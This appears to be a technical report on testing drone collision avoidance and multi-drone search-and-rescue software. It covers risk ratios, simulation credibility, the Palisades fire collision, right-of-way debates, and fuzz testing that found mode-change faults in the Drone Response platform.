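Amazon's 0.035 is not directly comparable with the limit of 0.3. For most aircraft types, Callari and colleagues counted a collision when the other aircraft came within 7 metres horizontally and 3.5 metres vertically. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) gives the usual limits for a near mid-air collision as 150 metres horizontally and 30 metres vertically. A drone that moves 30 metres can avoid an impact and still be well inside those limits.

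The drone limit allows 30% of near collisions to remain, a ratio of 0.3. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) estimates that pilots who avoid each other by sight achieve lower ratios, between 0.004 and 0.24. But a small drone is less likely to be hit than an aeroplane, so fewer near collisions become impacts. If one in 1,000 does, the drone limit gives a ratio of 0.0003 for actual collisions. The same study puts the equivalent ratio for two crewed aircraft between 0.0001 and 0.006, so the drone limit compares well.

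ASSURE also analysed data from 137 pilots and found the 2023 limits broadly consistent with human performance. In its flight tests, student pilots wore eye-tracking glasses and did not know the purpose of the experiment. The tests measured how well they spotted other aircraft in cruise flight, which is easier than spotting a drone while lowering a rescuer to a hillside.

### How simulations produce the ratio

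The simulations need realistic traffic. Katz and colleagues explain that researchers used nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States to build statistical models of how aircraft fly. One part of a model generates an aircraft's starting position, speed and other conditions, and another determines how these change from moment to moment. Researchers can then combine the resulting flight path with a drone's route to create an encounter.

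Callari and colleagues used models of this type for all the aircraft except balloons, and rotated and moved the paths to bring them near the drone. They also simulated missed detections and position errors, based on the real onboard system. The drone chose its manoeuvre by predicting that the other aircraft would continue in a straight line at constant speed, unaware of the drone.

A rescue helicopter may circle, hover or descend towards a casualty. The researchers acknowledge that low-flying aircraft such as patrol helicopters turn more often than aircraft cruising at high altitude. A service should add typical rescue manoeuvres to the simulation and report their risk ratio separately, because an average over ordinary traffic could hide poor results for them. It then needs flight tests to check whether the real sensors perform as well as the simulated ones.

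The risk ratio also does not measure how often encounters happen. Suppose a drone without avoidance would hit a crewed aircraft once per million flight hours. A ratio of 0.07 reduces this to once per 14 million hours, which meets SORA's limit of one per 10 million for airspace where pilots mostly avoid others by sight. If a helicopter working nearby makes encounters 20 times as frequent, the collision rate at the same risk ratio rises to about once per 700,000 hours, which exceeds the limit.

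The ASTM standard assumes that encounters with smaller crewed aircraft happen no more than once every four days on average. A helicopter searching the same hillside as the drones could meet them several times in an hour. The standard also excludes birds, terrain and obstacles, so a compliant drone can still hit a crane, as two of Amazon's did in Arizona in 2025.

### Testing whether the drones avoid one another

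The usual near-collision zone is too large for small drones. Two drones searching parallel lines 80 metres apart at the same height would count as a near collision for the whole flight. The 2025 edition of ASTM's detect-and-avoid standard defines a separate measure for collisions between drones but leaves its limits to future work. ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) also lists among its tasks guidance for crews that fly several drones. For now, a rescue service has to propose its own limit and persuade the regulator to accept it.

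Two earlier studies showed why ordinary test flights are not enough. SwarmFlawFinder (Jung and colleagues, 2022) used fuzz testing to move an extra drone around a simulated swarm until it disrupted the others. This revealed previously unknown flaws in four swarm algorithms, including some that led to crashes. SwarmFuzz (Yao and colleagues, 2023) falsified one drone's satellite position to make another hit an obstacle. It succeeded in about half of the cases, and larger swarms were more vulnerable. The search team could run a similar test by shifting one simulated drone's reported position by a few metres and checking the paths of the other five.

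*Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) uses real aircraft to compare a camera-based avoidance system with flight plans that include no avoidance. In several types of encounter, the aircraft consistently moved apart faster with the system. The plans without avoidance broke the safe distance by default, so the comparison shows that the system helps in these encounters. Fuzz testing is still necessary to look for encounters in which it fails.

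A formal proof can cover every case that satisfies its assumptions. Suppose two drones approach head-on at 10 metres per second, and each starts braking at 4 metres per second squared after a one-second delay. Each travels 10 metres during the delay and 12.5 metres while braking, so together they need 45 metres. Allowing for 3 metres of position error per drone and 1 metre for the size of the drones brings the total to 52 metres. They will therefore stop without touching if the measured distance between them is at least 52 metres when the delay starts.

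The proof fails if a gust weakens the braking, a position error exceeds 3 metres or one drone doesn't know that the other is there, which could happen if the drones learn each other's positions by radio and the link is lost. Each assumption therefore needs its own test, and the drones need a safe response if an assumption fails. A proof for two drones doesn't automatically apply to six, because braking for one neighbour may put a drone in the path of another.

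Proofs can also cover part of an avoidance system. Callari and colleagues prove that one of their backup rules for choosing a direction takes effect only if the drone's route turns by more than 72.5 degrees before the closest approach. The result rules out one source of unexpected behaviour in ordinary cruise flight, but doesn't prove that the drone will avoid a collision.

### The collision over the Palisades fire

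On 9 January 2025, a man launched a drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica, California, to look at damage from the Palisades fire, although the FAA had banned drones from the area. According to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), he flew it at least 2,500 metres and lost sight of it. The drone hit a Super Scooper, a water-dropping aircraft with two people on board, and made a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in its left wing.

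Firehouse's *Pilot of Drone that Hit 'Super Scooper' over Palisades, CA, Wildfire* (2025) reports that the aircraft landed, but repairs cost at least $65,169 and kept it out of service for five days. AIN's *Drone Pilot Who Crashed LA Fire Bomber Sentenced* (2025) identifies the drone as a DJI Mini 3 Pro, a model that weighs only about 250 grams. A judge sentenced the pilot to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention.

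Chambers and colleagues date this collision to 2022 and link it to connection problems after a change of flight mode. The Justice Department's account mentions no such problems. The collision is therefore weak evidence about flight modes, but it shows that even a very small drone can ground an aircraft that firefighters need.

Rescue services must also expect unauthorised drones. Law enforcement teams made 49 detections and intercepts in one day at the Palisades and nearby Eaton fires, according to the Forest Service's *Busy Airspace*. Known collisions with crewed aircraft are much rarer. The NTSB told GAO that five of its 37 US drone investigations since 2006 involved such a collision.

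### Drones that other aircraft cannot see

Most small drones can receive ADS-B, but the FAA bars them from transmitting it because it fears that large numbers of them would overload the frequencies. A helicopter pilot therefore gets no ADS-B warning that a search drone is nearby. Drones do broadcast a Remote ID signal, but it is meant to help the authorities identify them and their operators. GAO cites research showing that the signal's range varies greatly, even among devices that meet FAA standards.

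The drone may not detect the helicopter either. Gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters can legally fly without ADS-B in many places. The FAA can also let police and military crews switch it off for sensitive missions, and their aircraft may turn up at an emergency. Officials at the Department of Transportation told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid traffic.

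The FAA wants all aircraft to eventually share their positions electronically, which requires new two-way technology. GAO found that the agency had not specified the actions or technical milestones needed to get there. FAA officials said they had limited resources and had focused on waivers and the new rule for flights beyond visual line of sight. GAO recommended that the FAA define responsibilities, costs and milestones. The Department of Transportation agreed, but in mid-2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open.

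### Who should give way?

Drones must currently give way to all crewed aircraft. The proposed Part 108, still not final in early December 2026, would in some places require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to drones that do. Crewed aircraft that broadcast their position would keep priority. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft that are using airports or heliports, flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C), or flying over the most densely populated areas.

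An FAA advisory committee came up with the idea in 2022 and spent many hours debating it, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *A Risk-Based Approach*. Drone operators told GAO that ADS-B is the most effective detection method available. More sensors would make drones heavier, and so more damaging in a collision. On this view, it makes more sense for the few aircraft that don't broadcast their position to carry a small transmitter than for every drone to carry equipment to detect them.

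Pilots' groups want drones to detect all aircraft, including those that don't broadcast their position. They told GAO that gliders and ultralights without electrical systems cannot install standard ADS-B transmitters, and that some pilots worry about being tracked. An association of hang glider and paraglider pilots adds that its members cannot yield to drones that are hard to see and can fly much faster.

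The FAA plans to define a cheap portable transmitter that pilots could carry to keep their priority. But no manufacturer has built equipment to the agency's earlier standard for low-cost beacons, partly because of the cost. Tests in 2024 also found that a portable device's signal can weaken depending on its position and angle in the cockpit and on the aircraft's structure.

The pilots have the stronger argument on safety, because a right-of-way rule cannot help a pilot who doesn't see the drone. ASSURE's standard simulation allows 12 seconds between spotting another aircraft and manoeuvring. A helicopter flying at 50 metres per second covers 600 metres in that time, and its pilot is unlikely to spot a half-metre drone from that distance. The operators' concern about weight is reasonable for a drone that carries every sensor itself, but ground radar adds no weight to the drone.

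ASSURE's *A54 Final Report* (2021) also proposes reserving blocks of airspace for aircraft without ADS-B. An incident commander could similarly give the helicopter one valley and the drones another, or clear the drones from the area before the helicopter arrives. A drone one mile from its landing site takes about 160 seconds to return at 10 metres per second. A helicopter flying at 60 metres per second covers almost 10 km in that time. The warning therefore has to reach the drone crew while the helicopter is more than 10 km away, to leave time for landing. The service should practise clearing the area with one drone's link switched off, because that drone will not receive the order to return.

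## Testing from simulation to field flights

Developers usually test drone software in stages, starting with individual pieces of code on a desktop computer and finishing with complete missions outdoors. The early stages are fast enough to cover thousands of conditions, including dangerous ones such as six drones losing their links while a helicopter approaches. The later stages are slower, but they show whether the simulator left out something important.

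Jiang, Deng and colleagues report in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) that many commercial developers are short of time or equipment and skip the early stages, testing only in real flights. These developers risk discovering simple programming errors while a drone is in the air, and they cannot repeat a flight exactly to check a correction.

### What each stage can reveal

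| Stage | What the team tests | What it can reveal | What it misses | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | One piece of code | Wrong calculations, such as a faulty distance formula | Faults in how the pieces work together | Code version, inputs, expected and actual results |
| Software-in-the-loop simulation | All the flight software, on an ordinary computer with a simulated drone | Wrong decisions, mode conflicts, badly chosen timers | Problems with the drone's own computers and radios | Simulator version and settings, full logs |
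| Hardware-in-the-loop simulation | The real autopilot board or onboard computer, connected to a simulated drone | Slow processing, overheating, faulty connections | Real wind, vibration and motor behaviour | Hardware versions, delay between command and response |
| Controlled flights | A real drone in a net, on a safety line or over a closed field | Sensor errors, unstable flight | Long distances, difficult terrain, the pressure of a rescue | Flight logs, measured wind, every pilot intervention |
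| Mission trials | The full crew and all the drones on realistic ground | Whether the crew can complete a search safely | Rare combinations of conditions | All of the above, plus radio strength and crew actions |

Jiang and colleagues describe a landing system that went through most of these stages. The drone uses a camera to find a printed marker, then lands on it. In simulation, glare and shadows made the first version lose the marker, and its route planner had trouble with large obstacles. Two redesigns greatly reduced collisions and failed landings.

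The hardware stage exposed different problems. The developers had to convert the marker-recognition software to another format so that it would run fast enough on the drone's small computer, which made it slightly less accurate. They also had to manage the heat the computer produced at full power. In a warehouse, with the drone on a safety line, the system landed within 5 cm of the marker's centre. But it recovered poorly when the marker briefly disappeared, so the developers added a routine that makes the drone hover and search for the marker.

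A test can also pass at one stage and fail at the next. *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which one drone detects a person and sends the coordinates to a second drone, and both turn to face the person. The test passed repeatedly with the real onboard computers connected to simulated drones. In the field, message delays differed and some messages were lost, so the team had to change the receiving software.

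The same fault could be dangerous in the six-drone search. If the mission software reassigns strips of ground by radio and one drone misses the message, two drones may search the same strip. Once a team knows about such a fault, it can add delayed and missing messages to the simulation and repeat the test after every software update.

### Turning a requirement into a test

Developers have often judged a simulated flight by whether it looked right to them. *A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (Agrawal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter method, using a platform called DroneReqValidator. The tester takes a written requirement and specifies an environment, a mission and the rules that the drones must obey. Software checks these rules, which engineers call test oracles, throughout the simulated flight and reports a pass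 or a failure.

Suppose the rescue service requires each drone to stay at least 20 metres from its neighbours, measured horizontally, in wind of up to 10 metres per second (22 mph). The test could look like this:

| Part | In the simulator | In the field |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A terrain model of the search area; wind of 0, 5 and 10 metres per second from eight directions, with gusts; position errors of up to 3 metres | A similar slope, closed to the public; wind measured near the drones' flying height |
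| Mission | Six drones search strips 80 metres apart for two hours, with 18 battery changes and one return of all six at once | Two drones on neighbouring strips, then three, then six, each at its own height |
| Pass rule | The true distance between every pair is at least 20 metres from take-off to landing | The logged distance between every pair is at least 26 metres, and no pilot has to step in to keep them apart |
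| Invalid run | The wind never reached the set speed, or part of a log is missing | The same |

The field rule is stricter because nobody knows the drones' true positions outdoors. If each logged position can be wrong by 3 metres, two drones that appear to be 26 metres apart may be only 20 metres apart. Flying at different heights protects the aircraft if the horizontal separation fails during the test.

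The logs also need frequent entries and synchronised clocks. Two drones flying towards each other at 10 metres per second get 20 metres closer every second, so a log with one entry per second could miss a violation. With ten entries per second, the drones get only 2 metres closer between entries. If the clocks on the two drones differ by half a second, the calculated distance can be wrong by another 5 metres.

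Writing the test may show that the requirement needs work. For example, six drones taking off from one small clearing cannot stay 20 metres apart unless their landing pads are at least that far apart. The service has to space the pads this way or write a separate rule for take-off and landing.

Agrawal, Zech and Vierhauser (2024), in *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS*, extend the method from the simulator to the field. They define four levels of realism: component tests, simulation, simulation with real hardware, and field flights. The tester writes a "test story" containing the environment, mission and monitoring scripts, then runs it at each level in turn. Because the tester reuses the scripts, a pass means the same thing at every level, apart from allowances for measurement error. Running the levels in order gives the team a chance to find a dangerous fault before it can hurt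 anyone.

The paper's worked example requires a drone to complete a flight in gusts of up to 23 mph while deviating from its route by less than 5%. The paper shows how the documents and scripts for such a test fit together. It doesn't report field results or compare how many faults the process finds with how many ordinary testing finds, so the case for the process rests mainly on reasoning.

### What the DroneReqValidator experiments found

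The 2023 platform has more experimental evidence. The researchers used it to prepare their own drones for two real deployments, one to photograph people at an active airbase and one for a public search-and-rescue demonstration at a beach in August 2022.

The airbase test resembles the six-drone search test. Its written plan calls for six drones to stay at least 10 metres apart for an hour in winds of 10 to 25 mph. However, the published result is for a different rule. A simulated drone flew through a temporary no-fly zone, and the platform correctly reported a failure. In the beach test, a drone passed in wind of about 23 mph but failed at 30 mph, when it blew away over the lake.

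These two results place the drone's limit between 23 and 30 mph. A tester can halve this range by testing the midpoint, and can repeat this with each smaller range. Testing three more wind speeds this way would reduce the 7 mph gap to less than 1 mph.

The researchers included tests that they expected to fail, to check that the platform detected the failures. The search team should do the same by placing two simulated drones 15 metres apart and confirming that the separation test fails. Otherwise, a mistake in the monitoring script could produce hundreds of meaningless passes.

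The 2023 version could not yet simulate lost satellite signals, failed radio links or broken sensors, so it could test whether six drones stay apart in wind but not when they all lose contact and return home. Five software engineers tried the platform and mostly found the tests easy to set up. However, they came from the researchers' professional network, and ease of use is weak evidence that a tool finds faults.

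### Why one pass is not enough

Running the same simulated test twice can give different results because sensor noise and small timing differences affect the software's decisions. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 5,000 flights with PX4's obstacle-avoidance software and ran each test nine or ten times. In difficult layouts, the drone sometimes took different routes around the same obstacles, and some tests passed in one run and failed in another.

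If a fault causes a failure in one run out of ten, there is a 39% chance that nine runs will all finish without a failure. With 29 runs, that chance falls below 5%, as in the trials of pilots with surprise faults. The search team can save time by running every combination of wind speed and direction a few times, then repeating the combinations in which the drones came closest to breaking the rule.

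Khatiri and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether erratic decisions come before unsafe flight. They counted a flight as uncertain if the drone made inconsistent movements, such as turning back and forth in front of a gap. Three researchers manually labelled the flights in two sets of tests. They generally called a flight unsafe if the drone came within 1 metre of an obstacle, or within 3 metres on a risky path.

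| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled flights | 189 | 542 |
| Unsafe flights | 25 | 138 |
| Share of unsafe flights that were also uncertain | 64% | 89% |
| Share of uncertain flights that were also unsafe | 50% | 74% |

The team also built a detector that learned what normal changes in the drone's heading look like. On average, its first warning came 50 seconds before the drone got within a metre of an obstacle in the first set of flights, and 42 seconds before in the second. But in the first set, it flagged only 13 of the 25 unsafe flights, and 17 of its 30 warnings were for flights that stayed safe.

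Testers should examine how a drone passed, as well as whether it did. A drone that turns back and forth for half a minute before finding a safe route has passed, but a slightly stronger gust might have made it fail. These percentages may not apply to the search, because the tests used a single drone with a forward-facing camera and stationary boxes placed to cause trouble. A drone that drifts towards its neighbour in the wind may show no hesitation.

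Researchers also find difficult layouts with search algorithms, which move obstacles a little at a time and keep the changes that bring the drone closer to a collision. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) studies a way to save simulation time by using a neural network to help select the layouts worth simulating. According to the paper, geometrically equivalent layouts may not produce equivalent flights. A drone that avoids a tree on its left may still hit one on its right, so testers shouldn't assume one result covers both.

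### Tests written by language models

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, and people tend to test the problems they have already imagined. Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used language models for much of this work in *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*. One model writes a scenario using 205 accident and incident entries. After a person checks the scenario, other models turn it into a mission file and simulator settings. Another model examines the flight logs.

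The system produced 25 scenarios for five uses, including search and rescue. All the files passed automatic checks of their format and limits, such as a maximum height of 400 feet. Two of the researchers judged every scenario relevant and useful, although many were variations on the same idea, such as avoiding obstacles in smoke or over floodwater. The team simulated only one mission, city surveillance, so the experiment shows that the models could write valid files, but not that the scenarios would find faults.

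The log-reading model identified the failed sensor in all seven test logs. Every log contained a fault, so the test couldn't measure how often the model would raise a false alarm about a healthy drone.

Developers who tried the scenario writer liked its detailed scenarios but said they were too complex for existing simulators to run. In a river rescue, for example, the model described how a drowning person would move, which the simulator couldn't reproduce. The researchers used small models with at most 14 billion parameters. Today's models are far more capable and would probably write more varied tests. They could also help developers extend the simulators, but someone would still have to compare the new physics with real flights.

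A rescue service can use a model to propose unusual combinations of events to test, such as a battery change during a radio failure, but the service should take the rule for passing each test from its own requirements. If the model writes both the test and the rule, one misunderstanding could affect both and let faulty software pass.

### Which faults appear in a simulator

Simulators are good at exposing logic errors in drone software. In 2018, Timperley and colleagues studied faults that developers had fixed in ArduPilot and found that most occurred under simple conditions that a software simulation could reproduce. More recently, Chambers and colleagues tried to reproduce six simulated faults in real flights. Four recurred, but the two involving geofences and failsafes had different outcomes than in simulation. A team should therefore confirm the drones' failsafe responses outdoors, even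 if the drones passed every simulated test.

Wind is harder to simulate. According to Agrawal, Zech and Vierhauser, the popular simulators Gazebo and AirSim offer either constant wind or turbulence from a statistical model, and neither accounts for how hills and buildings redirect the air. A uniform wind pushes neighbouring drones in the same direction, so it may hardly change the distance between them. On a real hillside, a ridge may shelter one drone while its neighbour is in the full wind. The simulated separation test should therefore include runs with different wind for each drone.

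Satellite positioning also varies more than a simple noise setting suggests. Russell Bernal and colleagues found that one drone's reported position varied by about 4 metres on the ground and about 1 metre in the air. On the same day and at the same site, the drone reported ground heights of 270, 272 and 280 metres above sea level, while the terrain model gave 274 to 275 metres. That 10-metre spread is larger than the 7.3 metres between the height bands in the six-drone search, so two drones could end up at the same height if they measure height from sea level instead of from their take-off point.

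During flights with poor satellite geometry, one drone consistently flew too far to the left and almost hit some trees. The system also misplaced detected people by more than 10 metres in these tests. The researchers flew only two drones of one model, so other aircraft may do better or worse, but simulations need to include errors like these.

Simulations can miss physical problems with radios, sensors and motors. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026), a study of a drone that navigates without satellites, lists what its simulation leaves out or reproduces only partly, including vibration, electromagnetic interference, gusts, and delays in the motors and control surfaces. In a search, these effects could occur together, for instance when a drone corrects for a gust with a nearly empty battery.

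A simulator can also create problems that don't exist outdoors. *DroneReqValidator* (Zhang, Shivalingaiah and Agrawal, 2023) reports that two sources of elevation data sometimes disagreed, which made simulated drones fly below the ground. Simulating 20 drones instead of five also overloaded the computer's processor. An overloaded simulator may deliver messages late, so the team should record the processor load and confirm that the simulation kept up.

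### How a regulator can judge a simulator

Whether a simulator is credible depends on the claim it is used to support. A simple simulator may be enough to show that the mission software stops sending commands when a pilot takes over, since the result depends mostly on software logic. A simulator used to support a claim about separation in wind must also model gusts, position errors and the drone's response to them. The regulator should therefore ask which physical effects could change the result, and whether the simulator includes each of them.

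The next step is to compare the simulator's predictions with real flights. Agrawal, Zech and Vierhauser propose measuring the gap by comparing the recorded paths of simulated and real drones. The applicant should write down the predictions before flying and test them on flights that the developers did not use to adjust the simulator. Otherwise, a good match may only show that the developers tuned the simulator to those flights.

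Suppose the simulator predicts that two drones will come no closer than 37 metres, but in the field they come within 29 metres, so the simulator has overestimated their separation by 8 metres. If this is the largest overestimate in 20 similar flights, the chance that the next flight will have a larger one is about 1 in 21. The service could then require a separation of at least 28 metres in simulation to support its claim that the drones stay at least 20 metres apart outdoors. It would need to compare new simulated and field flights before relying on that 8-metre margin in stronger wind or with a different drone.

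A regulator without simulation experts can still check a simulator by picking a few scenarios that the applicant has not seen, asking for predictions, and watching the flights. It can also ask the applicant to reproduce in simulation a fault that first appeared outdoors. If the simulator cannot reproduce the fault, simulated passes are poor evidence that the developers have fixed it.

### The test record for the six-drone search

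The service needs a record for every safety requirement, including pilot takeovers, lost links and avoiding helicopters. For the separation requirement, it could contain the following:

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 20 metres between drones in wind of up to 10 metres per second, with any exception for take-off and landing |
| System tested | Drone model; versions of the autopilot, mission software and ground station; both lost-signal timers; return heights and landing points |
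| Simulator | Version, terrain data, wind model, random starting values and a list of effects it leaves out |
| Runs | Every pass, failure and invalid run, including failures from before a correction |
| Closest approach | The smallest distance for each wind speed and direction, which drones were involved and what they were doing |
| Field conditions | Wind, satellite signal quality, radio strength, battery voltage, temperature and pilot interventions |
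| Comparison | Predicted and measured distances for each field flight |
| Open problems | Known defects and conditions that nobody has tested |

Another engineer should be able to rerun any simulated flight from this record. Nobody can rerun a field flight in exactly the same wind, so the service should keep the original logs as well as the calculated distances.

The open problems should lead to limits the crew can follow. If the strongest wind during the field flights was 7 metres per second, the service has only simulated evidence for stronger winds. It can limit searches to winds of up to 7 metres per second until it has flown in stronger wind, or explain to the regulator why the simulator is reliable up to 10 metres per second.

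## Finding faults that the usual tests miss

Some dangerous faults appear only under conditions that nobody thought to test, such as a pilot taking control two seconds after take-off begins. Fuzz testing can search for such conditions automatically.

Chambers and colleagues built a fuzz-testing tool, SaFUZZ, to test what happens when the mission software, the autopilot or the pilot changes what a drone is doing. They tried it on Drone Response, a multi-drone search-and-rescue platform that their research group has developed over eight years with two or three professional software engineers. Drone Response has the same software layers as the six-drone search. SaFUZZ found faults that the developers had missed for 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

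### How SaFUZZ works

People carry out the first four steps and the last one. The tool does the rest.

1. Someone who knows the system draws a hazard tree. The one for Drone Response has four branches: failed changes of state, failsafes that do not work, a badly placed throttle when a pilot takes over, and features that interfere with one another.
2. The team writes a fuzz specification, a file that lists the values each test may combine. These include the state of the mission software, the autopilot's mode, the pilot's command, the delay before it and the quality of the satellite signal. The experiment used three specifications, covering takeovers, failsafes and geofences.
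3. The team plans a mission that takes the drone through the states it wants to test. A geofence test, for example, needs a route that reaches the geofence.
4. The team writes the test oracle as a decision tree that labels each flight a pass, a failure or invalid. A flight is invalid if the drone never reached the intended state, or had already left it when the command arrived. The tree took about six hours to build, plus an hour or two for corrections.
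5. SaFUZZ flies the simulated missions. It waits until the drone first reaches the chosen state and mode, starts a timer, and sends the command when the timer runs out. After each flight it resets the simulator.
6. The tool sorts the failed flights into clusters with similar settings, then picks the most and least typical flight in each cluster.
7. It runs more tests around each of these flights and looks for the smallest set of conditions that produces the failure. It draws the result as a fault tree.
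8. Developers review the fault tree and decide whether it shows a real fault, a missing requirement or a mistake in the oracle.

### The takeover that the drone ignored

The fault that Chambers and colleagues label F2 shows why the seventh step is useful. In these tests, the pilot switched to POSCTL (manual position control) during take-off. SaFUZZ made 20 runs for each range of delays:

| Delay before the pilot's command | Runs that failed |
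|---|---|
| 0.05 to 1 second | 100% |
| 1 to 5 seconds | 65% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 0% |

A developer who saw only this table might conclude that the software needs a few seconds to get ready, and tell pilots to wait five seconds before taking over. The next table sorts the results by the autopilot's mode when the command arrived:

| Autopilot's mode | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| STABILIZED | 100% |
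| OFFBOARD | 0% |

Drone Response begins each take-off in STABILIZED mode and then changes to OFFBOARD. It ignored every takeover attempt before the change and accepted every one after it. The delay before an attempt mattered only because it determined which mode the drone was in. The team had not known about this behaviour.

The first table also gives a rough idea of when the mode changed. If the delays were spread evenly between one and five seconds, and the change always came at the same moment, a failure rate of 65% puts it at:

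1 + 0.65 × 4 = 3.6 seconds

With only 20 runs, the true figure could easily be a second earlier or almost a second later. A five-second rule would not be a safe fix, because the longer a drone stayed in STABILIZED mode, the longer it would fail to respond to its pilot. The developers need to make the software accept a takeover in both modes, then repeat both sets of tests.

### What the tests found

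The three specifications produced 3,600, 6,480 and 1,080 tests, or 11,160 in total. The tests took 248 hours on one desktop computer, an average of 80 seconds each. SaFUZZ reduced the 77 failed runs to 11 cases. The lead architect of Drone Response and one of the researchers examined these and identified seven faults in how the system handled modes or states, one fault in PX4 itself and three false alarms.

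All three false alarms came from the oracle. PX4 treats its hovering mode as POSCTL on a multicopter because the aircraft behaves much the same in both, but the decision tree required the two modes to have different names. The team corrected the tree.

The researchers then tried six of the faults on a real hexacopter, using the same version of the software.

| Fault | In the simulator | In a real flight |
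|---|---|---|
| F1 | The drone ignored a command to land while hovering | It began to land, then flew on to the next waypoint |
| F2 | It ignored a takeover early in take-off | The same happened |
| F3 | When OFFBOARD came on during a landing, it switched back and forth between the two modes and followed an old setpoint | The same happened, and the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash |
| F4 | After a geofence breach sent it home, it ignored a takeover until it had landed | The fault did not recur |
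| F5 | It ignored a command to return home during take-off | The same happened, and the crew could not disarm it until they had made another take-off by hand |
| F6 | A noisy satellite signal made it switch between landing and taking off | Not flown |
| F7 | After a geofence warning, it ignored a takeover | It responded at once |
| F8 | PX4 failed to disarm after a landing in STABILIZED mode | Not flown |

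The two faults that did not recur both involved the geofence. Chambers and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulator reproduces geofences poorly. In the field, the geofence often triggered earlier than expected. The timing of commands may also explain why the faults did not recur. During the real flights, one person watched the screen and told the pilot when the drone had reached the right state, so the commands cannot have been timed as precisely as in the simulator.

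The 77 failures also do not show how often Drone Response fails. If the first 3,600 tests had been spread evenly over the possible settings, about 60 would have requested POSCTL within a second of take-off. F2 should have made all of those fail, yet only 10 of the 3,600 tests failed for any reason. This may be because the published specification pairs the take-off state with OFFBOARD mode, in which F2 does not occur.

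### What the developers found in 18 months

In January 2024, the researchers set aside a frozen copy of the software while the developers kept working on the main version. By July 2025, the main version was 889 commits (saved sets of changes) ahead. The researchers tested the frozen copy that month, so their results could not have helped the developers before then.

To see which faults the developers had found on their own, the researchers read the 147 commits that mentioned an autopilot mode or a state of the mission software, went through the list of reported problems, and questioned the architect. The developers had found only one of the seven mode and state faults, F1, which they fixed in July 2024 with four commits that added a missing landing failsafe. They had found one other fault of this kind, in a feature added after January 2024.

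### Why these faults survive

The layers pass their tests separately. Tests of the mission software usually assume that the autopilot and the pilot behave as expected, and tests of the autopilot assume the same of the mission software. Neither shows what happens when the pilot requests POSCTL mode while the mission software is waiting for OFFBOARD mode.

Many simulated tests count a flight as a pass if the drone completes its mission on time and stays close to its route. A drone that ignores its pilot and carries on with the mission would therefore pass.

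Better rules for judging a drone's behaviour are hard to write. *An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) examined 569 bugs in PX4 and ArduPilot and found that developers relied heavily on experts to judge whether a drone had behaved correctly. For example, if a drone can fly between two points by two different routes, both may be correct.

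A test of the pause command should check that the drone has stopped moving, as well as checking its flight mode. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, found that PX4 can respond to a pause command by changing its mode to Hold while the drone continues to the next waypoint. An oracle that reads only the mode would record a pass. A pilot who had paused a drone to let a helicopter through, and was watching only the mode on the screen, would think the drone had stopped.

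**The conditions last only a few seconds.** With 30-minute batteries, the six-drone search involves 24 take-offs. If F2 lasts 3.6 seconds each time, the search software would ignore its pilot for a total of 86 seconds in 12 aircraft-hours, or 0.2% of the time. Testers who took over at random moments would need about 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance of finding the fault, whereas a single attempt at the start of a take-off would find it.

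Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Avis*, describe a similar fault in ArduPilot at the end of a flight. If the motion sensors failed when the drone was less than 2 metres above the ground, the software broke off the landing and tried to fly home. It measured height by satellite positioning, which is too imprecise so close to the ground, and the drone crashed. The landing took less than 4 seconds of an 80-second flight. Random testing would have needed almost 10 hours for a 98% chance of finding the fault. Avis, which concentrates on sensor failures around mode changes, found it in one hour.

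**Test pilots avoid dangerous situations.** Chambers and colleagues left F8 out of their real flights because landing in STABILIZED mode could cause a crash, and F6 because they could not control the satellite signal. Both decisions were sensible, but any team that makes them will accumulate flight hours without testing these conditions. Hundreds of safe flights may partly reflect the pilots' skill at avoiding danger.

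The architect decided that F5 was a missing requirement. Nobody had specified that a drone should land if it receives a return command just after leaving the ground, so tests based on the existing requirements could not have found the omission.

### What the bug records show

The public records of bugs fixed in PX4 and ArduPilot offer a way to check these explanations. At first sight, the records suggest that timing and conflicts between layers are minor problems.

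*A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Taylor, Boubin and colleagues) examined 277 bugs from 2016 to 2020. About 21% could cause a crash or make the pilot lose control. Developers could reproduce 74% under default settings, and only 6% required specific hardware or special timing. At most 29 involved several parts of the software or a shared library.

In *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, Timperley, Afzal and colleagues found a similar pattern in 228 ArduPilot bugs. Only 13 required events to happen at the same time, and 10 appeared during failsafes or recovery. Of the 219 bugs that did not depend on the command-line interface, seven needed more than one type of input, such as a command from the ground station combined with a stick movement.

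However, these records list only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed. A kind of fault that is hard to find will be rare in the records even if it is common in the software. Timperley and colleagues warn that simple bugs may be over-represented because they are easier to report and fix. Both studies also cover the autopilot, whereas most of the SaFUZZ faults arose in the mission software above it.

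F2 would also have counted as an easy bug to reproduce, because a single command triggers it every time under default settings. The hard part is thinking of the test, so a fault that takes a minute to demonstrate can go undetected for years.

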